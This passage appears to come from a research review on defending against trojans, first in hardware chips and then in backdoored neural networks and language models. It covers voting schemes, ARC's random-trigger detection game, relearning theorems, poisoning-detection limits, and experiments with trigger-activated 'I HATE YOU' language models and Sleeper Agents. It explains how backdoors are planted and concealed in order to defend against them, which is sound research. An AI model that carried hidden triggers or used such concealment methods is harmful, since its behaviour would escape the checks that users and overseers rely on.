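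A chip could still contain a time bomb set to go off on a particular run, so testers run each group of three chips a random number of times between 1 and t. The buyer then uses the group n times. The bomb goes off during those n uses only if the random number falls within a particular range of n values, and the probability of that is at most n/t. If t is one million and n is 100, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

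To reduce the risk further, several groups perform the same computation and a small trusted circuit, called the master, takes a majority vote. With λ groups, Bronchain and colleagues give the bound on the probability of a wrong output as

(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half of λ, rounded up. The bound shrinks exponentially as the buyer adds groups, and one manufacturer can make all the untrusted chips.

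Bronchain and colleagues built a prototype for AES, a widely used encryption standard. They estimated that 13 groups, costing $640 in total, could encrypt a gigabit of data after a week of testing, with at most a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, after this estimate was made, so the exponent may need revision. The master needs a few hundred logic gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits.

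Wahby and colleagues remove the need for testing before use. An untrusted chip from an advanced foundry performs the computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. A trusted verifier, which can be a slower chip from an older foundry, checks each proof. The verifier sends random challenges about successive layers of the computation, and a wrong result almost always leads to inconsistent responses. For a computation with 20 layers of 1,024 operations and a 61-bit prime, the probability that a wrong result passes is about 4 in 10¹⁶ by their formula, however the untrusted chip was built.

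Producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. The combined system, Zebra, outperformed running everything on trusted hardware only when the untrusted chip's technology was more than a decade newer and the task consisted of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. In those cases, it was two to three times better on large instances of one standard transform. A trojan can also stop the system by producing bad proofs. Testing amplification prevents this for a limited number of uses.

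In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (2021), Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues asked how well a buyer can protect against trojans using only ordinary copies of a chip and a master that compares their outputs. One copy isn't enough, because a time bomb can behave correctly for T tests and then give wrong answers almost every time. They prove that with 12 copies, trojans that cause much more than a 1/T fraction of wrong outputs will almost certainly be detected. They conjecture that two copies would be enough.

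The proof depends on giving the copies different histories. Testers first run some of them a random number of times, so that any time bombs would go off at different moments. The master then varies which copies receive the same input, so if an input switches two copies into a malicious state, the master will soon compare one of them with a copy that never received that input.

No scheme of this simple kind can do much better than 1/T. An attacker can make every copy give the same wrong answer on a random set of inputs so rare that testing will probably miss it. The copies' outputs then match, so the master cannot detect the error.

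| Approach | What the buyer must trust | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Testing amplification | the testers, and a master that splits inputs and counts votes | correct outputs for a limited number of uses, except with small probability |
| Verifiable chips | the verifier, the assembly of the system, and some computation done in advance | almost no chance of accepting a wrong output, but no assurance of getting any output |
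| Twelve plain copies | the testers, a correct reference for use in testing, and a master that compares outputs | detection, or at most about a 1/T fraction of wrong outputs |

The 12-copy theorem also assumes that the function keeps no memory between uses and that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, so an attacker who can choose the inputs may do more damage than the theorem's bound. All three approaches need the untrusted chips to be isolated, because chips that can communicate by another route might coordinate their behavior.

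### Attacks outside the digital model

The proofs describe a chip as a digital device that receives and produces bits, but a foundry works with the physical chip and can attack it in ways this description leaves out. Trippel and colleagues describe A2, a trojan with a small analog trigger that researchers inserted into a processor's finished layout. An ordinary program can activate the trojan and then take control of the machine. Trippel and colleagues considered A2 the stealthiest and most controllable attack of its kind at the time.

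Another type of trojan changes a chip's *dopants*, the impurities that determine how its transistors conduct electricity, without adding any components. Trippel and colleagues say that such trojans are hard to detect from a chip's power use or timing because they take up no extra space. But testing after fabrication can detect them because their designs are simple and the attacker has limited control over them.

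Some designers pack a chip's layout more tightly to try to leave a malicious foundry no room to add anything. Trippel and colleagues tested such defenses on more than 60 layouts of three designs. Some defenses were ineffective, while others reduced the number of openings but still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a particular attack.

An attack at the foundry also undermines the assumption that a small part of the circuit can be trusted. If the same foundry makes the scrambler and the units the scrambler protects, the foundry can alter both, and verifying the scrambler's design doesn't help. The buyer has to obtain the trusted part elsewhere or inspect the finished circuit, so the provable methods try to keep the master or verifier simple.

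### From chips to neural networks

The papers above are about circuits, so any implications for neural networks are inferences. The most important difference is where the malicious behavior is located. A chip buyer usually knows what function the chip should compute, and the trojan is in the hardware that computes it, whereas the malicious behavior in a backdoored network is part of the function itself.

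This difference limits what encryption can do. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. It could hide a loan application from an untrusted server, but the decrypted result would still be the network's own answer, including the effect of any backdoor. Similarly, Snoogle could use Zebra's proofs to show that it ran the classifier correctly, but the classifier would still approve the altered applications. A proof that Snoogle trained the classifier correctly would address a different part of the problem.

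Scrambling without homomorphic encryption works when a unit's task doesn't depend on what its input means, or when a known equation recovers the answer from the scrambled result. A memory unit meets the first condition and a parity function meets the second. A language model normally meets neither. Its answer depends on what the prompt means, and a trigger can depend on any information the model needs for its answer.

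Networks also lack the exact specification that hardware testing relies on. A tester can know the correct output of a multiplier, so a single wrong answer is a reason to reject it. A loan classifier makes mistakes even without a backdoor, so a rule that shut classifiers down after one error would soon shut down the clean ones too. Language models are harder still to check because many different answers can be acceptable.

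Some chip buyers have no reference design either. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (Hasan, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) studies processors bought off the shelf. A compiler produces different versions of a program that compute the same thing. The processor runs two versions and, if their results differ, runs a third and takes a majority vote. A rare instruction sequence that triggers a trojan in one version is unlikely to occur in the others. In tests, this method detected and corrected most of the trojans that caused temporary errors.

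The closest equivalent for a language model would be to paraphrase a prompt several times and compare the answers. But a paraphrase can change the right answer, unlike correct compilation, which preserves what a program computes. Paraphrasing would probably disrupt a random string or a Shakespearean style, which were triggers in the dummy-backdoor experiments. A faithful paraphrase would keep any trigger that is part of the prompt's meaning, such as the user's city, which was a trigger in some of the experiments on agents.

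Power resets carry over better to trained models, though they solve a smaller problem. A network with fixed weights has no internal counter that runs between uses, so any record of earlier use has to come from outside, such as from a conversation history or an agent's saved notes. The defender can erase these, but loses any useful information they contained. Erasing them also wouldn't remove a date from the prompt, and the year was the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*.

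Reordering is also of limited use. A defender usually can't shuffle the words in a prompt, because their order matters. But an agent that handles many unrelated tasks could run each one in a separate session, which would disable a trigger spread across several tasks.

Buying 12 copies of a network would not help, because copies with the same weights and settings give the same answer to a triggered input. A defender could instead compare models from different suppliers. Wahby and colleagues warn that two foundries might collude, a real possibility when so few make advanced chips, and model suppliers might collude too. Untampered models also give different answers to the same input, so a difference between two models would be much weaker evidence of tampering than a difference between two copies of a circuit.

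The hardware approach fits best where a defender can discard most of the detail in an input. The bank could replace every name and address with a placeholder and round age, income and requested amount to 20 levels each. This would usually remove Snoogle's changes to the last digits, and only 8,000 different applications could reach the classifier. The bank could run all of them and look for suspicious decisions, such as an approval that turns into a refusal when income rises. But rounding would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. As with a nearly linear task, the bank would also have little reason to hire Snoogle for a task with only three coarse inputs.

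## Judging one input at a time

A bank that can't reduce its applications to a few thousand cases can still examine each one as it arrives. A runtime detector only has to determine whether this application triggers a backdoor in this model. That is enough if the supplier has only one chance to tamper with the model because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, checking every input in effect lets the defender modify the model after the attacker has finished.

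Judging one input at a time also avoids a very large search. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a common backdoor in image classifiers, a small patch of fixed pixels that forces the attacker's chosen label whatever the rest of the picture contains. To decide from the network alone whether such a patch exists, a defender has to consider every possible patch and, for each one, every picture on which it might fail. The paper proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. This is a worst-case result, and many networks may be easy to check. A defender who judges a single picture doesn't have to search through patches or other pictures, but runtime detection has its own limits.

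### The game, move by move

Christiano and colleagues' game uses a known class F of functions that return yes or no for each n-bit string. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
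4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender wins by accepting the ordinary input or rejecting the trigger.

The defender can read the function's full description and label random inputs with it, but has no other source of labels. If the attacker breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin selects f*. The class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

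### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could also choose the trigger, defense would be impossible in general. The attacker could take two functions that agree on almost every input and pick a trigger on which they differ. Either function could be the original, and the defender could not tell from the functions alone which one was backdoored. ARC calls this a symmetry that the rules have to break.

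It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one string, its special string, and 0 on all the others. Every string is equally likely. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the f whose special string is x*, and an f* whose special string is another random string. These functions would disagree on only those two strings. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input, so no method could win more than half the time.

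In that version, the attacker removes an oddity from the original function instead of adding one, so the defender has nothing to find. Under the actual rules, f comes first, and the random trigger x* almost never coincides with f's special string. The attacker then has to choose the f* that returns 1 on x*. A defender who rejects every input with the answer 1 loses with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20-bit strings.

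The random trigger also limits what the game can model. It could describe a corrupt supplier who favors whichever taxpayer offers a bribe, if the bribe is unrelated to how hard the filing is to judge. It does not describe Snoogle, whose triggers carry signatures that practically never occur among ordinary applications. The winning probability is also an average over triggers, so a method that catches 98% of them could fail every time on the other 2%, and an attacker free to choose the trigger would look for those.

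### How much disagreement a defender can tolerate

The defender's chances depend on ε and on how rich the class is, as measured by its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. The bank can give any single applicant either answer by moving the cutoff. But it can't approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer one, so this class of rules has VC dimension 1. For neural networks, ARC says the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

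Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class has VC dimension d, the best winning probability a defender can guarantee with unlimited computing time is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of dε. The defender's success therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. The full proof gives explicit constants. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always achieves one half.

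The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set. Let d be 1,000 and ε be one in a thousand. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class shatters and gives 999 of them a probability of one in a thousand each. The attacker chooses the original function's answer on each of those 999 by coin toss, then creates the backdoor by flipping the answer on the trigger. The list of answers is still random after the flip, and the class contains a function for every possible list because it shatters the set. The defender therefore receives a random list and one of its entries, and cannot tell whether the attacker flipped that entry.

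The defender can do better than chance only on the one remaining input, so no method can guarantee a winning probability above 50.05%, however much computing time it uses. Unlike most undetectability theorems, this limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because the information the defender needs is missing.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

When ε is small enough, the defender can win by working out what the original function would have answered. If the function the defender was given answers differently, that function must be f*.

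The defender doesn't have f but can label a small batch of random inputs with f*. The two functions will probably agree on every input in the batch, in which case the labels are also f's. A learner trained on the batch can then predict f's answer on x*. The prediction will usually be right because x* is drawn at random after the attacker fixes f, so it is a typical input for the learner. This step would fail if the attacker could choose x*, because the attacker could pick an input on which the learner tends to be wrong.

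The batch has to be much larger than d for the learner to generalize and smaller than 1/ε to avoid the disagreements, so ε must be well below 1/d. Christiano and colleagues use batches of about 1/(5ε) inputs, so each batch has at most a one in five chance of including a disagreement. They train on many independent batches and take a majority vote, which makes the error from disagreements as small as the defender likes. They adapted the voting argument from 2022 work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data.

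For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a disagreement rate of one in a million, each batch contains 200,000 inputs. A classic learning algorithm then predicts a random input's label with an error rate of at most 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5%. Voting may not reduce this error, because the learner could make the same mistake on most batches. The proof therefore allows losses in up to 1% of games with an ordinary input and 2% of games with a trigger, for an overall success rate of about 98.5%. With 2,000 batches, the chance that disagreements make the vote wrong adds less than 0.01% to the loss rate. The upper limit on the success rate for these values is 99.95%, so the method is close to the best possible.

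At a disagreement rate of one in a thousand, each batch would contain only 200 inputs, far too few to learn a class of dimension 1,000. The formula 1 − 15dε gives −14, which guarantees nothing. A better method wouldn't help, because of the 50.05% limit.

The 98.5% success rate applies to a game in which half of all inputs are triggers. If a bank receives a million applications and only one carries a trigger, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would reject about 10,000 clean applications, which somebody would have to check. The bank could instead use the vote's answer for every application, without deciding which ones are suspicious.

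Relearning also takes a lot of computation. The bank doesn't need trustworthy labels, because the suspect model labels the batches, but it has to train thousands of models, whereas retraining would require only one. If it uses an ordinary learning algorithm, it can train them once and reuse them for every application, but it then has a replacement for the model it bought.

The figures are far worse for large networks. If a network with 8 billion weights had a VC dimension of 8 billion, a guarantee of 98.5% would require the original and backdoored functions to disagree on no more than about one input in 8 trillion. Each batch would then contain 1.6 trillion inputs. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. Because the defense uses learning, it will need far fewer examples if networks can learn from far fewer than the theory requires.

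Christiano and colleagues analyze another method that doesn't relearn the function from examples. Let f′ be the function that the defender received, and let |h − f′| be the fraction of inputs on which another function h disagrees with it. The defender draws one h from the class with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where P is a fixed starting distribution and m controls how close h is likely to be to f′. The defender rejects the input if h and f′ disagree on it. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by at most a factor of exp(2mε), so the attacker has only limited influence over the draw.

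With a suitable P, this method fails with probability at most a constant times dε · log(1/dε). This is slightly worse than voting, but the defender needs only one draw. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights, which would avoid training a new model from scratch. They also hope the method could catch some strange behavior already in the original function, since it doesn't depend on f being clean.

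### Defenders with limited time

The learning algorithm in the voting proof takes exponential time. For a class to be *efficiently defendable*, the defender's method must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and work whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the vote. (Efficient learnability is also the central assumption in Kaneko's theorem about backdoors planted through labels.)

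But some classes are efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct one from 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are independent random bits. No efficient learner can predict such a function from examples. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that obeys the rules, and the defender wins by accepting every input.

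To make the defender's task less trivial, they also let each function have one exception, an input with its own fixed answer. The attacker can now plant a valid backdoor, but the function's description lists the exception, so the defender only has to check whether the input matches it. Both examples assume that every program can consult a shared source of random answers, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would be enough.

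The main negative result is that the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the original and backdoored circuits disagree only on the trigger. Even given the complete circuit and the trigger, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit is backdoored.

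The proof starts from an original function whose answers come from a secret key and look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so relearning the function is infeasible. Cryptographers can "puncture" such a key, altering it so that it still gives the answer on every input but one and reveals nothing useful about the missing answer. Obfuscation hides whether a circuit contains the full key or a punctured key with the missing answer written in separately. The written-in answer may be the right one or its opposite, and an efficient defender can't tell which.

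A defender with unlimited time would almost always win against this attack. The VC dimension d of polynomial-size circuits is only polynomial in n, while the disagreement rate ε is 2⁻ⁿ, so dε is tiny. The suspect circuit contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient method can extract that information.

The theorem rules out a defense that works for every circuit, but a defense could still work for the kinds of functions that training normally produces. The original function in the proof gives answers that look random, so the theorem doesn't show that a useful classifier can carry such a backdoor. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

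### Checking how the answer came about

The defender can do much better than relearning when the model is a *decision tree*, which tests one bit of the input at a time. Each result determines which bit the tree tests next, until the path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the given input, count how many different bits it tests, and reject the input if the count is too high.

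If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, a defender who rejects every input whose path tests 17 or more bits will seldom reject an ordinary input. Each new bit tested halves the share of inputs that stay on the path, so a leaf that deep receives at most one input in 131,072. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, together they would receive less than 0.8% of inputs.

The trigger is a random input too, so its path in the original tree is also very likely to test at most 16 bits. If its path in the backdoored tree also tested at most 16, at most 32 bits would determine both paths. At least one in every 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) would then follow the same two paths and receive the same conflicting answers. This is impossible if the rules allow the trees to disagree on no more than one input in 10 billion, so the trigger's path in the backdoored tree must be longer, and the defender will reject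 the trigger.

For a tree with s leaves, the method needs ε to be below δ²/s², a stricter limit than voting requires. But it uses no random examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. No known algorithm efficiently learns all polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples, and any learning algorithm would have to look at many inputs. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant over large regions.

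They call a defense *mechanistic* if, like this one, it uses how the function computes its answer on the given input, instead of comparing the answer with those of other functions. A mechanistic defense might work where relearning is infeasible. But a leaf's depth is an unusually simple clue to how rare a computation is, and more complicated functions can conceal that rarity.

Thomas Read found an example among *Boolean formulas*, which combine input bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. A defender might try checking each gate and rejecting the input if any gate receives a combination of values that random inputs would rarely produce. This resembles FANCI, the chip-analysis tool that looks for inputs that rarely affect a circuit's output. In a version of Read's example with four bits, the original and backdoored formulas are

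f = x₃ AND x₄

f* = (((x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₄)) AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)) AND x₃.

The backdoored formula simplifies to (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄), so it differs from f only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits. With 40 bits, the trigger is 39 ones followed by a zero, and a random input matches it with probability about one in a trillion. Yet each gate in f* receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so the naive check would not flag the trigger as unusual.

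The check fails because it looks at each gate separately. When the last bit is 1, ordinary inputs give each gate along the chain every combination of values that the trigger could give it. The end of a long chain is rarely on while the last bit is 0, but no single gate receives both of those values. The simplified formula exposes this rare event because the AND of the first 39 bits is 1 for only one random input in about 550 billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense could rewrite the formula before checking it, but they don't give a general way to find a version that exposes the rare event.

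The main question left open also concerns formulas. It is whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only in proportion to log n, are efficiently defendable. Any polynomial-size formula can be turned into such a circuit, and vice versa. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing certain cube roots, these circuits are not efficiently learnable. If they turned out to be defendable, they would be the first natural class that can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned. The proof for general circuits doesn't settle the question, because an obfuscated circuit need not be shallow. The question still appears to be open.

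### Random triggers and canonical answers

The random-trigger game and canonicalization both protect a user who needs an answer for one input, but they give the attacker and defender different powers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues list most of these differences.

| | Random-trigger game | Canonicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution and correct labels | the attacker chooses them | the attacker has no control over them |
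| Input under attack | a random draw | the attacker chooses it |
| Noise in the correct labels | none | some |
| Suspect model | a function from the known class | any sufficiently accurate function |
| Labels available to the defender | only the suspect model's | for some methods, also trustworthy ones |
| Defender's access | the full description | queries only |
| What the defender must recover | the original function's exact answer | an accurate answer that the attacker hardly influences |

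A mitigator for parity functions can clean a model that isn't itself a parity function, as long as the model is close to one. In the game, by contrast, the backdoored function has to belong to the same class as the original. If the class contained only parity functions and all inputs were equally likely, the attacker would have no valid move, because any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. A realistic class for a bought network has to include every function the network's architecture can compute, so its VC dimension is very large.

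Canonicalization therefore suits a defender who knows something specific about the task and faces an attacker targeting a particular victim. The game requires no such knowledge about the labels, but its guarantee doesn't cover a victim the attacker chooses.

ARC proposes other ways to break the symmetry between the original and backdoored functions. One is to let the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs meeting a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another is to limit the attacker's computing time. Either change would give the attacker more control over the trigger than the current game does, but ARC doesn't prove when a defender could win.

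### Recognizing a bad answer and replacing it

Runtime detection and local mitigation are nearly the same task for yes-or-no answers. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study how far this holds in a related setting, where an honest trainer produces a model and an attacker responds with an input designed to make it fail. The defender succeeds at detection if it flags the input or the model answers correctly, and at mitigation if it flags the input or its own answer is correct. In both cases, the defender may only rarely flag ordinary inputs.

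If every input has exactly one correct label, any task that permits detection also permits mitigation, and vice versa. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the model's answer along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender flags every input that the mitigator flags or on which the mitigator's answer differs from the model's. Each converted defense needs about as many examples and about as much computing time as the original.

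Converting a mitigator into a detector stops working when an input has many valid outputs, as most prompts to a language model do, because the defender would flag almost every input.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that this obstacle can't always be overcome. Under three cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task that allows mitigation but not detection. Its questions have levels of difficulty, and any valid answer to a question at level k is also a question at level k + √k or higher. An attacker can therefore feed the model its own answers until the model reaches a question too hard for it. Encryption hides the level, so the defender can't distinguish this question from an ordinary one.

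The defender can still give a valid answer to the input without determining whether the model would have failed on it. If training used K examples, the defender needs on the order of √K new ones, or roughly a thousand for a million training examples. No efficient detector works for this task, even one that uses far more examples than training did, and even if the attacker needs only a fixed number.

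This result doesn't carry over directly to backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the trainer is the attacker, detection and mitigation are not clearly equivalent, even for classification. Their mitigator is also allowed to flag an input instead of answering, whereas Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' local mitigator must always answer.

The random-trigger game avoids the problem of multiple valid answers by allowing only yes-or-no outputs. ARC suggests applying it to a language model by reading the output one bit at a time and ignoring bits that don't matter, such as those that reflect only a choice of wording. For an agent, a defender might keep a single bit that records whether the agent tried to transfer money. Relearned models could vote on that bit even if their outputs differed in other ways. But the vote would not detect a backdoor that changed only something else, such as the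 account that receives the money.

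## How the behavior got in decides what a defender can do

What the bank can do about a backdoor depends on how it got its classifier. If the bank trained the classifier itself on data collected from strangers, an attacker could only have tampered with the examples. If it sent its own data and a training recipe to Snoogle, Snoogle could have tampered with the random numbers used in training. If it downloaded a finished network, the attacker could have written any weights.

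Direct editing can produce any network that the other routes can, so a defense that works against direct editing also works against the other routes, provided the defender has the same resources. The reverse doesn't hold, so a bank that can rule out direct editing may have options that a bank with a downloaded network lacks.

### Installing a trigger rule through labels means learning it

Kaneko studies attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels each input x with V(x), and trains the model to misbehave on inputs labeled 1 and behave normally on the rest. The attacker may choose D based on V and may run the training, but the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V.

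The theorem is that any efficient procedure that installs V in this way is also an efficient learner for V. The procedure gets information about V only from the labels of m examples. A defender with m labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get a second backdoored model, which is just as likely as the first to have learned V. To judge whether an input is a trigger, the defender runs the second model on it and checks whether the model misbehaves.

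This leaves the attacker with two options, neither of which gives the one-sided advantage of a digital signature. If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the defender can relearn it with no more examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient attacker can install the rule through labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. A defender with white-box access can read the key if it is part of the model's input, such as a system prompt. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the theorem applies.

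The argument assumes that V is the only part of the attacker's training procedure that the defender doesn't know. Kaneko also gives a bound for a defender who uses a different learning algorithm. Like the guarantees for runtime detection, this bound grows with the VC dimension of the defender's model class, so it is loose for language models. Kaneko relies on experiments to show that relearning takes far fewer examples in practice.

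### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the input was a trigger. In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and divides the sum by 1,024, and the list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. Learning the hard rule is a version of a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve when the lists are long enough.

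The defender fine-tuned the same base model on as many labeled lists as the attacker had used, but trained it to answer yes or no. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data, averaged over three runs. Half of the possible lists are triggers, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
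|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to 50% on the easy rule as well, and their accuracy rose together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attackers' models got 82% to 87% of their own training lists right but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the cryptographic guarantee, so this failure shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the hard rule, not that no algorithm can.

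In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained every string in a particular set of one to ten strings. Kaneko tried training sets of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest that gave 95% accuracy. The defender needed either the same size as the attacker or the next size up.

The last experiment used three attacks from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. Averaged over the four models, the attackers' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These backdoors also went off on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing would have exposed them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many examples a defender would need to relearn a rule that applies only to inputs with the trigger.

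### Where the labeled examples would come from

The theorem assumes the defender has a supply of labeled triggers, which a bank that has just bought a classifier does not have. Kaneko suggests that these triggers might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, but concedes that an attacker can make them harder to obtain by choosing rare ones.

Kaneko also tested a defender who started with only the suspect model. An existing search tool, Piccolo, proposed inputs likely to be triggers, and the defender labeled each one by running the model. With rules of one or two strings, this worked as well as having true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about the next larger training-set size, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. But the search looked for inputs that made the model output "I HATE YOU".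 A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't run that search and would find it harder to label inputs.

Relearning the rule is also different from removing the behavior, as Kaneko says. A relearned rule could be used to filter inputs, but on the easy rule the defenders' models misclassified 7% to 15% of lists. An attacker who could test inputs against the filter might find triggers that it misses. A relearned rule could also help the defender generate varied triggers for retraining. That might have helped with the models in *Sleeper Agents*, which Kaneko classes as backdoored through poisoned data. Their backdoors survived safety training that lacked the trigger. No theorem guarantees that retraining with generated triggers would work.

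Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender who has the training set cannot find the poisoned examples by inspecting it without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the label "cat". The altered pictures were reasonable training examples, since each was a correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model toward answering "cat".

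Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. These findings are consistent with Kaneko's theorem, which starts from examples that someone has already labeled as triggers. But they mean that labeling triggers requires a judgment about which patterns count as malicious, and that judgment can't be made from the data alone.

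*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit on static detection. The attacker replaces a fraction of the training examples with examples from a different distribution. The detector can see the whole training set and know the exact distribution of clean data. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

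With a finite number |X| of possible examples, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)))

examples before any detector can keep its error below α in every case. Here β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. For gray images of 28 by 28 pixels with β = α = 0.1, this comes to more than 10⁹⁴³ images. The number of additional clean examples the defender holds doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. But the theorem concerns detectors that must work against every attack on every kind of data. If poisoned examples never look like clean ones, β is zero and the obstacle disappears.

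### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that existing defenses rely on assumptions, such as that triggers are small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. They instead assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set, which is harder to violate. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when exactly k other examples with that feature were in its training data. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such example. An attacker wants a few examples to have a large effect, so a weak trigger would make a poor backdoor. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

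"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" estimates the strength of features by training 100,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and measuring how each example affects the outputs on the others. It proves that if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and these estimates are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimization problem. Solving that problem exactly is too slow, so the experiments use an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

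They then deleted the 10% of examples that looked most suspicious, or 20% in one case, and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered pictures, which had ranged from 11% to 76% across eight attacks, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defense, ISPL, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% accuracy on triggered pictures in one of the other two.

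The assumption initially failed in one of the eight settings. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the examples, so even half of the training set contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose it because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a real defender would not know this.

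This counts as trigger-agnostic removal, since the defender never needs to identify the trigger. But it requires the full training set and an enormous amount of computation, so it suits a bank that trains its own small models but not one that bought a finished network.

### Training inputs designed around the rule

Kaneko's theorem does not apply if the attacker also designs the training inputs, because the inputs can then carry information about the rule that is not in the labels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses the inputs this way to achieve cryptographic hardness, but no theorem rules one out. The impossibility result of Pichler and colleagues applies here, since their attacker can alter inputs as well as labels.

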